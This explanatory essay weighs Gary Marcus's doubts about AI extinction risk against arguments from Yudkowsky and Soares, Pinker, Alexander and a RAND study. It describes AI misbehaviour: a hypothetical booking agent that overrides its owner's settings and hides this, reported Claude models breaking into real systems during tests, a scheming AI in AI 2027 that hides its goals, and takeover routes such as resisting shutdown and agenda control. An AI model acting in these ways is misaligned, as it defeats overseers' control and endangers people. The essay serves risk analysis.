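The bet with Miles Brundage is a better test, because the two men agreed on the terms. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects rapid progress. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

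- follow a new film, and say what happened and why without inventing anything
- do the same for a new novel
- write obituaries of New York Times quality without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help
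- write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. On money alone, the bet is good for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). A panel of judges will decide. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried.

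On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". That was harsh then and is harder to defend now. The last task is the closest to done. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis 17.4 million lines long, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000. But the bet's clarified terms require success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. The discovery task is also within reach, if the judges accept mathematics as science and find a result that, unlike the Riemann proof, needed little human help.

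Other tasks look further off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models playing a complex board game repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience, which suggests they may struggle with the video games. The best model scored 56% when Epoch asked it to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. As for books and screenplays, Mowshowitz, who is generally impressed by AI, wrote in November that it remains "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight of the other tasks.

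Marcus could therefore easily win. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows that early forecasts gave him an 83% chance. The forecasters did not share his general pessimism, since the same page lists a 99% forecast that AI will reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. They doubted that AI would manage eight of the ten tasks in three years. A win for Marcus would show that AI in 2027 was still not general. It would be much weaker evidence about whether AI was dangerous, because shutting down a power grid doesn't require the ability to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

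Marcus's clearest mistake was about mathematics. Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw how quickly AI would advance there, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Many others also expected slower progress, but Marcus sounded more certain than they did. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

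Todd, a writer who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but were still too conservative. Todd himself had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Still, a listener who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well, which is evidence against dismissing their timelines as sales talk.

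Many of the forecasts he scored concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress is easy to measure. The cautious majority was right about the wider economy, since AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment. But nearly all the wrong forecasts about AI's abilities were too low. That doesn't prove the next forecast will be too low, but it is a reason to distrust any confident claim that an ability won't arrive soon, including Marcus's.

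### LLMs with tools

Many of the most impressive results of 2026 came from LLMs connected to other tools, such as search engines, computers that run the code they write, and proof checkers. The clearest case is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that rejects any line of a proof that doesn't follow from earlier ones by explicit rules. If an LLM invents a false step, Lean returns an error and the LLM can try again. The LLM may hallucinate as much as before, but the mistakes don't reach the finished proof.

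Marcus counts such systems as support for his own approach, and he has a point. Lean is the kind of symbolic system he wants to combine with neural networks, and nobody could have checked 17.4 million lines of proof by eye.

But if Marcus defends himself this way, he can no longer rely on step 4. If "LLM" means only the trained network, it may be true that LLMs will never be superintelligent, but people can infer very little about their safety from that, because companies are already building LLMs into larger systems. If "LLM" means the whole product, including its tools, the results of 2026 are evidence against the claim that it is stuck. Marcus can't take credit for hybrid systems while treating the limits of unaided LLMs as a reason to expect a long wait. If he is right about how to build better AI and the industry has started to do it, dangerous AI should arrive sooner.

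Marcus has one good reply available, which is that automatic checkers exist only for some kinds of work. A computer can tell whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, and a hacker can tell whether a password worked, but no software can certify that a research finding is important or that a novel is any good. AI's record in 2026 roughly fits this pattern. It has done very well where a machine can check the answer and produced mediocre work where only a thoughtful person can. If the pattern holds, adding tools will produce superhuman specialists long before it produces a superintelligence. Nobody knows whether it will hold, and the rising scores on freelance work are some evidence that it won't.

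### How reliable does a dangerous AI have to be?

The argument from technical limits also assumes that an AI must be good at nearly everything before it can do enormous harm. Marcus himself rejected this in 2023, when he wrote that an agent's power to do damage depends heavily on what it has access to. A system that can break into a hardened company network is dangerous even if it draws cluttered charts.

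An AI's unreliability protects people less if the AI can correct its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful plan has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the plan, it works about 0.6% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). If the AI notices each mistake and can retry that step once, its chance of failing any given step drops from 5% to 0.25%. The whole plan then works about 78% of the time, even though the AI is no more accurate on each attempt.

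So much depends on whether the AI can spot its own errors and whether those errors have consequences. On AISI's range they had very little consequence, because no defender was there to raise the alarm. In a real network, a clumsy first attempt might end the attack. In its botched experiment at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra, a capable model, failed to spot its mistake and based a conclusion on it. In most steps of a plan to seize control of a country, no error message would appear and other people would be trying to stop the AI.

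The reply is therefore strong against anyone who thinks present AI is too stupid to cause a catastrophe, but Marcus does not think that. AISI's result makes his 2023 scenario of an AI-assisted attack on the American power grid look more plausible. The reply is weaker against his doubts about extinction, because a plan to kill everyone would need many more steps to go right, most of them outside any computer.

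Unreliability also creates a risk that the argument from technical limits leaves out. The same defect that makes an AI bad at carrying out a long plan makes it hard for its developers to be sure that it will obey them. Marcus complained in 2025 that LLMs hallucinate even after being told not to, and added that they may also harm people after being told not to.

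## Would an AI have a reason to harm humanity?

An AI that its developers can't fully control isn't necessarily dangerous. Most machines that go wrong just stop working. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to keep working extremely well at something people didn't want, and it would need a reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly have such a reason, but Gary Marcus thinks they haven't shown this.

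### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when it had another name, and Soares is its president. Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence himself at the time. He now thinks anyone who did so with present knowledge would kill everybody.

The book he and Soares published in 2025 is about future systems rather than the ones people use today. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out its argument in detail. It comes down to six premises:

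1. Somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. Companies are trying to, they stand to profit from it, and no law of physics forbids it.
2. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. A chess program feels nothing, but it acts as if it wants to win, because defending its queen and laying traps wins games.
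4. The goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream.
5. Hardly any goal is best served by a world with people in it, so a superintelligence would see little use in keeping them around.
6. Humans would lose the resulting conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In their account, the AI would kill people because it could use their atoms for something else, not because it hated them.

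Yudkowsky and Soares do not always sound equally sure. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a MIRI statement they helped write, calls it "very likely" that a superintelligence would be goal-oriented and "very likely" that it would pursue the wrong goals. If "very likely" means 90% (an invented figure), and it is also 90% likely that a wrong goal leaves no room for people, then the chance of all three is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is well short of certainty but still an appalling risk to take.

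### Marcus's verdict

Marcus's review in the Times Literary Supplement is friendlier to the book than his later posts suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the review's list of points of agreement in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus accepted that an AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to solve alignment, and that superintelligence could come relatively soon and be dangerous. He also accepted that AI's short-term benefits may not be worth its long-term risks. Together, these points are already a good reason to slow down.

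He then boiled the argument down to three premises. In September 2026 he reprinted excerpts from the review, which he considered still relevant.

| Premise, as Marcus states it | His verdict |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than humans | Mostly accepts it |
| Any AI smarter than every human will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans | Much less firm than the book makes out; existing AIs have shown no malice |
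| Humans can do nothing to stop this except not build it | Also much less firm; the AI might win a conflict, but need not |

Mowshowitz, who broadly sides with the book, objects to Marcus's wording of the premise about motive. In Mowshowitz's version, a superintelligence built with current techniques would in effect maximize some goal and rearrange the world to suit it, and people would be unlikely to survive. Their deaths would be a side effect, like the deaths of frogs when a builder drains a pond to make a parking lot, but Marcus's phrase "seek to eliminate all humans" describes them as the aim.

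The objection is a good one, so the absence of malice in today's AI hardly counts against the book. Marcus himself described the view more accurately in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to "harvest our atoms". In July 2025, he listed the traits of a dangerous leader, one of which was outright malice "or at least a kind of reckless indifference". By the same reasoning, indifference should be enough to make a powerful AI dangerous.

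Marcus has a stronger case when he objects to the word "inevitably", because showing that a superintelligence could harm people without malice does not show that it would. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone "will die", and even Mowshowitz thinks they are overconfident.

### Paperclips and good intentions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most famous example of a machine that kills without malice. In it, people reward an AI for making paperclips, and when it runs out of metal, it starts using the small amount in human bodies. In an older video for the website Big Think, Marcus said he did not think this was "a realistic terror".

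One of Marcus's reasons was that machines of the time could not make paperclips unless somebody showed them every detail. That reason is much weaker now. Another was the game of Go, in which players compete for territory. He said computers had gone from being unable to play it to beating the best humans without developing any desire for real territory. But a Go program can only place stones, and land would not help it win. We can therefore learn very little from Go programs about the kind of AI people fear, which would know about the world outside its task, be able to act there, and do its task better with more resources.

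Marcus's best reason for doubt was that a machine clever enough to hunt people down for their metal would have to understand a great deal about the world, so it would be unlikely to misunderstand what its owners wanted. Events have partly supported him. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* observes that the most advanced systems seem much more human than Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have expected. A chatbot asked for help making paperclips will not assume that the user wants an infinite number of them.

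Understanding what someone wants is different from caring about it. A burglar knows that the homeowner wants to keep her jewelry and takes it anyway. Marcus's answer was to give machines common sense along with a basic law against harming humans, an idea he credited to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. "But once we do that, I think we'll be OK," he said. Mowshowitz points out that Asimov's robot stories are largely about how such laws go wrong. In the kind of symbolic system Marcus favors, a programmer could at least write the law explicitly, but she would still have to define "harm" in a way that allows surgery.

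In 2023 Marcus himself pointed out the flaw in this sort of reassurance. He called Yann LeCun's argument circular because it assumed that developers could build the harmless AI everybody wants. Marcus agreed with LeCun that the smartest party does not always win, but added that LeCun's company, Meta, could not even stop its language models from making things up.

The charge of circularity is fair, and it also applies to Marcus's video, where he assumed that developers would build basic values into machines before the machines became resourceful enough to be dangerous. His argument about common sense gives a reason to expect machines to have understanding by then, but not to expect them to have those values.

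Steven Pinker, Marcus's doctoral supervisor, later endorsed LeCun's argument, according to Marcus. Pinker has also made his own version of it. A page on the writer Richard Hanania's website quotes Pinker as saying that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would think it natural to build an AI whose goal was to maximize its own power. In 2022 he ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The remark dismayed readers who discussed it under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, because the standard argument doesn't require an engineer to build a lust for power or a machine to develop one.

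### How a harmless goal can lead to a grab for power

The standard argument is called instrumental convergence. Very different goals call for many of the same means. Money, computing power and information are useful for almost any purpose, and an AI that is switched off can't achieve anything. An AI might therefore try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its task is.

A reader replying to Pinker on Hanania's site gives an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks a superhuman AI to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis. If the problem is hard enough, the AI's best plan may be to take over as many supercomputers as possible and search for counterexamples. Claude actually reached a proof by working with a mathematician for months, which is mildly reassuring, though Claude is not the unstoppable, single-minded machine that Minsky had in mind.

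The same reasoning applies to ordinary tasks. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a table at a popular restaurant. The restaurant will release one table online at a random moment tomorrow, and the agent will get it if it is running at that moment. The agent runs on her laptop, which she switches off for eight hours every night. Its chance of getting the table is therefore 16 in 24, or about 67%, but it can raise that to 100% by changing her settings so that the laptop stays on.

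Suppose a woman asks an AI agent only to book a restaurant table for two. If the agent always picks the plan most likely to succeed, it will change settings and open extra accounts in case the restaurant blocks hers. If she is likely to cancel the request when she finds out, the agent also has a reason not to tell her.

The stakes here are tiny because the agent is weak and has only dinner to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an agent that could do the same with power stations and factories. Whether such an agent would have a reason to try to gain control of those power stations and factories is a separate question from whether it could kill everyone.

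### Where the inference can fail

The agent in the restaurant example cares only about getting the table. Suppose it also cared about what its owner would allow, and treated overriding her settings as worse than a 33-percentage-point drop in its chance of getting the table. It would then let the laptop sleep and accept the lower chance. So instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to an AI, but whether the AI would seek power on balance depends on what else developers have managed to make it care about. The argument that it would seek power therefore depends mostly on the book's claim that developers will fail to give an AI the goals they intend.

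The kind of goal matters too. An agent with a limited goal, such as booking a table, has no use for more computers once it has finished. AI Frontiers retells a version of Bostrom's story in which even a limited goal ends in disaster. The AI makes the million paperclips people asked for, can't be completely sure it has counted them correctly, and eventually turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. But that only happens if the AI will do anything for a tiny gain in certainty, and an agent content to be 99% sure would stop long before then.

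None of this applies unless an AI also has lasting goals of some kind. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling such goals into their definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Steering takes memory, feedback and persistent goals as well as prediction. Google Maps, for example, can predict your commute but cannot clear the traffic. The logic is sound, but companies are now working hard to add those missing parts, because an agent that can finish a job is worth more than one that only gives advice.

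Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, doubts that an AI's goals would be as alien as the book expects. Developers train today's models on human writing, and when the models misbehave, the motives are usually familiar. For example, "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and responded with jealous rage when it failed. This was alarming but hardly alien, and developers have since made such open hostility very rare. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. It is therefore odd that he now treats the fact that AI is grown instead as a main reason to expect such goals.

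Kraus finds a similar weakness in the comparison with evolution. Nobody supervised natural selection, but an engineer can pause training, test the system on awkward cases and make changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these tests have limits, because an AI that developers can safely test is in a different position from one powerful enough to kill them, just as a spacecraft on a test stand is in a different position from one near Mars. If an AI behaves well only because it is weak, nobody will find out until it is strong. This is the book's best answer to the optimists, but it assumes a fairly sharp break between AI too weak to be a threat and AI too strong to stop. If AI becomes more powerful gradually, developers ought to see smaller failures before a fatal one. Kraus and Collier both think the book fails to establish such a break. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend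 on rapid progress, but she disagrees.

### Four break-ins

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

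Anthropic examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, and judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include an incident that British government testers reported.

These incidents count against the views that an AI must be malicious to do damage and that common sense arrives along with ability. The models were skilled enough to break into real companies' systems but did not take seriously the signs that they had done so. A careful human tester would have stopped and asked. In that respect the incidents fit the book's picture of an AI that keeps going because continuing completes the task, but they fit Marcus's picture of powerful, unreliable software at least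 as well.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of power-seeking. The testers had told the models to break into computers, so the models were not gathering resources for another purpose. In the restaurant example, they are more like an agent that keeps booking tables at the wrong restaurant than one that secretly takes control of the laptop. Stronger evidence would be a model that, while doing an unrelated task such as tidying a spreadsheet, took passwords or extra computing power, or tried to stop people from switching it off. The models also did not hide what they were doing, as an AI would have reason to do if it knew its developers would object and meant to carry on anyway.

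The incidents did not persuade every skeptic. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan and Lehmann discussed what the incidents did and did not show.

### Pinker against Alexander

Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued about the same question that autumn. Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published four arguments instead. Alexander answered them in October, and Pinker responded with a long essay in November.

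Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. A superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in 2030, it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker treats this as a doomsday fantasy, and the details are lurid. But the story illustrates instrumental convergence, because the AI kills people for obstructing its other plans, not out of a desire to dominate them.

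The story makes the theory hard to test, because an AI that is biding its time behaves just like one that is on our side. Years of good behavior could not settle which one we had. Evidence would have to come from weaker systems that tried to deceive people and got caught, or from researchers who learned to read an AI's goals from the numbers inside it. If a thorough search for both kinds of evidence found nothing suspicious, that ought to count in Pinker's favor.

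In the first of his four arguments, Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans to clever ones and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, uses "intelligent" in its ordinary sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He also says that mental abilities tend to go together, both across animal species and across AI models, so the models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He recalls a 2022 debate involving Marcus, who had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say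 how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly.

The evidence better supports Alexander's view, although AI in 2026 is brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at office work, which gives Pinker some support. But neither man's view of intelligence settles what an AI would want. A much smarter booking agent would see more clearly both that keeping the laptop on all night helps it get the table and that the owner wants the laptop off. Which of the two it acts on depends on what its developers have made it care about, however smart it is.

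## Could AI kill every human being, and must a warning say how?

Even if an AI had a reason to get rid of people, it might not be able to. Gary Marcus thinks killing every human being would be extremely hard, even for a superintelligence, and complains that people who predict it never properly explain how. He is right about the difficulty, but his complaint about missing explanations is weaker, and neither point is much evidence about whether humans could permanently lose control.

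### The last one percent

Marcus expects humanity to survive because people are genetically diverse, widely spread and resourceful. Genetic differences mean that a disease rarely kills everyone who catches it, and most disasters miss somebody because people live almost everywhere. People also respond to danger by hiding, quarantining themselves and looking for a cure. Covid, which he said "didn't come remotely close" to killing everyone, killed about one person in a thousand.

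There are also a great many people to kill. The table assumes a world population of eight billion.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (roughly Covid) | 7.99 billion |
| 1% (Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe) | 7.92 billion |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, and it would still leave about as many people as now live in Germany. Raising the death rate by less than one percentage point, to 99.9999%, would cut the number of survivors by a factor of 10,000, to about 8,000. They might be enough to start again if they lived close together. If they were scattered evenly, a city of ten million would have only ten survivors, who might never meet. But the people most likely to escape a global disaster live in remote communities, where they already have neighbors.

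Marcus's evidence from Covid is limited because nobody was directing the virus, so nothing sent it back to islands it had missed. An AI trying to kill everyone could look for the survivors. Past plagues show that humanity is unlikely to be wiped out by accident, but they are weaker evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt.

### RAND tries to find a way

In May 2025, RAND, an American think tank that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could deliberately kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as skeptics. Their hypothesis, essentially Marcus's argument, was that no one could describe a scenario in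 which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They left out the collapse of civilization and any other outcome with survivors. They then looked at how an AI might use three familiar dangers.

The hypothesis held up best against nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, and Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

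The team found an engineered pandemic harder to dismiss and judged it a plausible extinction threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening, because it would have to reach them some other way.

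The team concluded that if an AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could survive by moving toward the poles. But it also concluded that an AI could in principle leave humans nowhere to live by secretly organizing the production, on a vast scale, of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, which is a weaker conclusion than the one his team set out to test. They could reject extinction by nuclear war with some confidence, but not the other two. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the result by calling AI "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own.

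The most useful part of the study is a list of four things an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its plan until it was too late
- the ability to keep going without people

Vermeer says that an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

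The last requirement is the best argument against extinction by 2030. Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and for now people provide all of them. An AI that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon stop running. It would first need enough robots to run power stations and factories, and Marcus put the chance that Elon Musk would get his planned billion robots out this decade at "near zero".

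The first requirement is more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of whatever the AI is doing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a mostly sympathetic review of their book, gives the examples of an AI that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or runs machinery that produces enormous waste heat. Such an AI could cause extinction without aiming to, but it would need an industrial base far larger than anything on Earth today. These examples therefore concern a later and much more powerful system than the one RAND had in mind.

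In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, objected that Vermeer's team had given no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that humans already know. The objection is fair, and it means that no list of failed methods can prove humanity safe. It also makes the warning very hard to test, because whenever someone shows that a method would fail, others can reply that the AI will think of another. One reader of the post asked for a single example of a strategy RAND had missed.

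### Has anyone said how?

Marcus made the same demand more angrily in September 2026. He wrote that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He thought that nobody had done so properly, and that people who warn of extinction were "selling humanity short" and knew nothing about how war works.

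Some warnings do describe how AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which an AI releases a disease that leaves humanity dependent on it for cures. Marcus called this part of the book weak and unconvincing. In the passage Pinker quotes from *AI 2027*, the forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines".

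Alexander and his co-authors therefore saw two of the problems RAND identified. Their AI can run its own industry before it kills anyone, and it goes after people who have isolated themselves. But they give only half a sentence to the hardest part, finding the last few thousand people. Marcus is wrong if he means that nobody has offered a scenario, but he has a much better case if he means that nobody has worked one out convincingly.

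Some people who take the danger seriously share this doubt. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a scenario in which an AI builds robot factories and then invents self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within hours or days. He writes that a large part of him "still screams out that there must be practical bottlenecks" that the story leaves out.

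Nobody has published a thoroughly worked-out plan for killing everyone, and one good reason is that publishing it would be reckless. The better a risk proponent met Marcus's demand in public, the more useful the answer would be to a murderer. But a warning can be specific without giving instructions. RAND's four requirements don't explain how to build a weapon, but they give people something to look for. Axios has a similar list of abilities that AI would have to improve greatly, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Anyone can ask how far AI has come on each.

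### The chess reply

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction often answer the demand for a scenario with an analogy to chess. If you play against a grandmaster, you can be almost certain you will lose, but you can't predict which moves will beat you. If you could, you would be as good as the grandmaster. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

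The reasoning is sound for chess, and the Elo rating system shows how precise it can be. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing any of the moves.

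But the formula requires a value for *d*, and ratings are calculated from past games, while humanity has never played against a superintelligence. A superintelligence would by definition be better than us at planning, but we don't know how large its advantage would be or how much it would matter.

Chess players also start with equal forces and obey fixed rules. In a real conflict, humans would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switch, while the AI might start with only an internet connection. The AI would be more like a grandmaster playing without a queen or rooks, and even a grandmaster loses to an ordinary club player if the handicap is big enough. The handicap is shrinking, though, as companies give AI agents access to more systems.

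In some games, extra skill stops helping. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe, because a player who makes no mistakes can always draw. RAND's result on nuclear war is a little like this. If there are too few warheads to kill everyone, aiming them more cleverly won't change that. It is unclear how many other ways of killing people have a similar limit.

The Argument's reviewer prefers to compare humans with small children. A five-year-old who spills superglue and hides the evidence can't foresee how her parents will find out, so her plans to trick them fail. This comparison avoids the problem of fixed rules, since family life has few. But parents are also bigger than their children and own the house, and a parent who could only talk to a determined five-year-old by telephone would find her much harder to manage.

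The chess analogy has another weakness, which matters most for extinction. A player wins by checkmate, usually while the loser still has several pieces on the board. So even if the analogy showed that humanity would lose, it would not show that everyone would die. To predict extinction, a risk proponent also has to explain why the winning AI would go on to kill everyone, which depends on the AI's goals.

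### How much does a failure of imagination prove?

Marcus gave a good reply in 2023 to the demand he makes now. He discounted his own failure, "sitting on my couch", to think of an extinction scenario, and asked who in 1990 had foreseen social networks with a billion users. He also admitted that some scenarios were already "faintly imaginable", such as criminals using AI to make new toxins and losing control of them.

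Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route to extinction exists. If one does, a clever person thinking on a couch has a 20% chance of spotting it. If he finds nothing, the probability that a route exists falls to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8, divided by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5). If a team of specialists with an 80% chance of spotting it found nothing, the probability would instead fall to about 17%. Failing to imagine a route is therefore weak evidence against one when nobody has looked very hard, and stronger evidence when the search is better.

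RAND's search for extinction scenarios was much better than anyone's casual speculation. Vermeer's team started out believing that no scenario would survive scrutiny and ended up with two they could not dismiss. This ought to make Marcus somewhat less confident, even though both scenarios face huge practical obstacles.

Marcus is right that a warning of human extinction deserves more belief if it explains how extinction would happen. But a long and vivid story can mislead, because every added step must also happen for the story to come true. The explanation needs to show how the AI would get past the known obstacles, above all its dependence on human workers and the existence of isolated communities. The published scenarios give little detail on either.

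### Losing control without losing lives

The resilience argument is about whether people would survive, so it barely applies to permanent loss of control. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) list "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" as a separate risk, alongside malicious use and large-scale social harm.

The Observatory's strongest objection to RAND is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population by the Observatory's calculation. Taking control would therefore be much easier for an AI than killing everyone, and it could then take its time deciding what to do with its subjects.

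The figure of 0.01% makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. An AI would need something comparable to the German army before a small number of deaths could have the same effect. The occupation also ended after five years, because countries outside the Netherlands defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside country to defeat it.

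RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how humans might also give up control without any attack. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, worked with a mathematician to model how groups make decisions as AI takes a larger part in them. They identified three ways people could lose power. Organizations can automate people out of decisions, AI systems can become members of the groups that decide, or AI can choose which options people see. Boudreaux calls the last one agenda control and thinks it would be practically invisible.

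Suppose a city council asks an AI to prepare its budget. At first, the councillors study dozens of possible plans, but a few years later the AI sends them only three to vote on. They keep all their formal powers but never learn about the plans the AI left out. Boudreaux worries that millions of individually sensible decisions like this could leave no human really deciding anything. People might then be unable to reverse the change because they had forgotten how to do the work, because removing AI from so many institutions would cost too much, or because the AI would not give power back.

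The strengths Marcus lists would help little here. Genetic diversity protects people against disease, but it wouldn't stop them from relying on a convenient budgeting tool. Living all over the planet would help only if people in some places refused to use the tools. Human resourcefulness would help more, but people lose skills they stop practicing.

This danger does not depend on a superintelligence or a hostile machine either. It fits Marcus's fear of mediocre AI, including systems that make hiring decisions affecting millions of people. His estimate of "maybe 3%" is for extinction, not for the chance that people will hand over control and be unable to take it back.

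### Catastrophe before doom

Marcus concludes that governments should worry about catastrophe first. He thinks p(catastrophe), his term for the chance of one, is much higher than p(doom). Catastrophe is also a more immediate danger, because it does not require a superintelligence.

The economist Noah Smith drew a similar distinction when he spoke to Shapira on Doom Debates, saying that it is easier to bring down civilization than to kill off the species. He still considered the risk from a godlike superintelligence small. He was more worried about AI that does what people ask, like a genie, because some people would ask for terrible things. Unlike Marcus, he thought engineered plagues made the risk of extinction or collapse from that kind of AI fairly large.

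Extinction may deserve priority even if catastrophe is more likely. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. A catastrophe that barely meets Marcus's definition would also kill 80 million people, so it would have to be certain to match that. At his 2025 estimate of 3%, extinction means 240 million expected deaths, three times as many.

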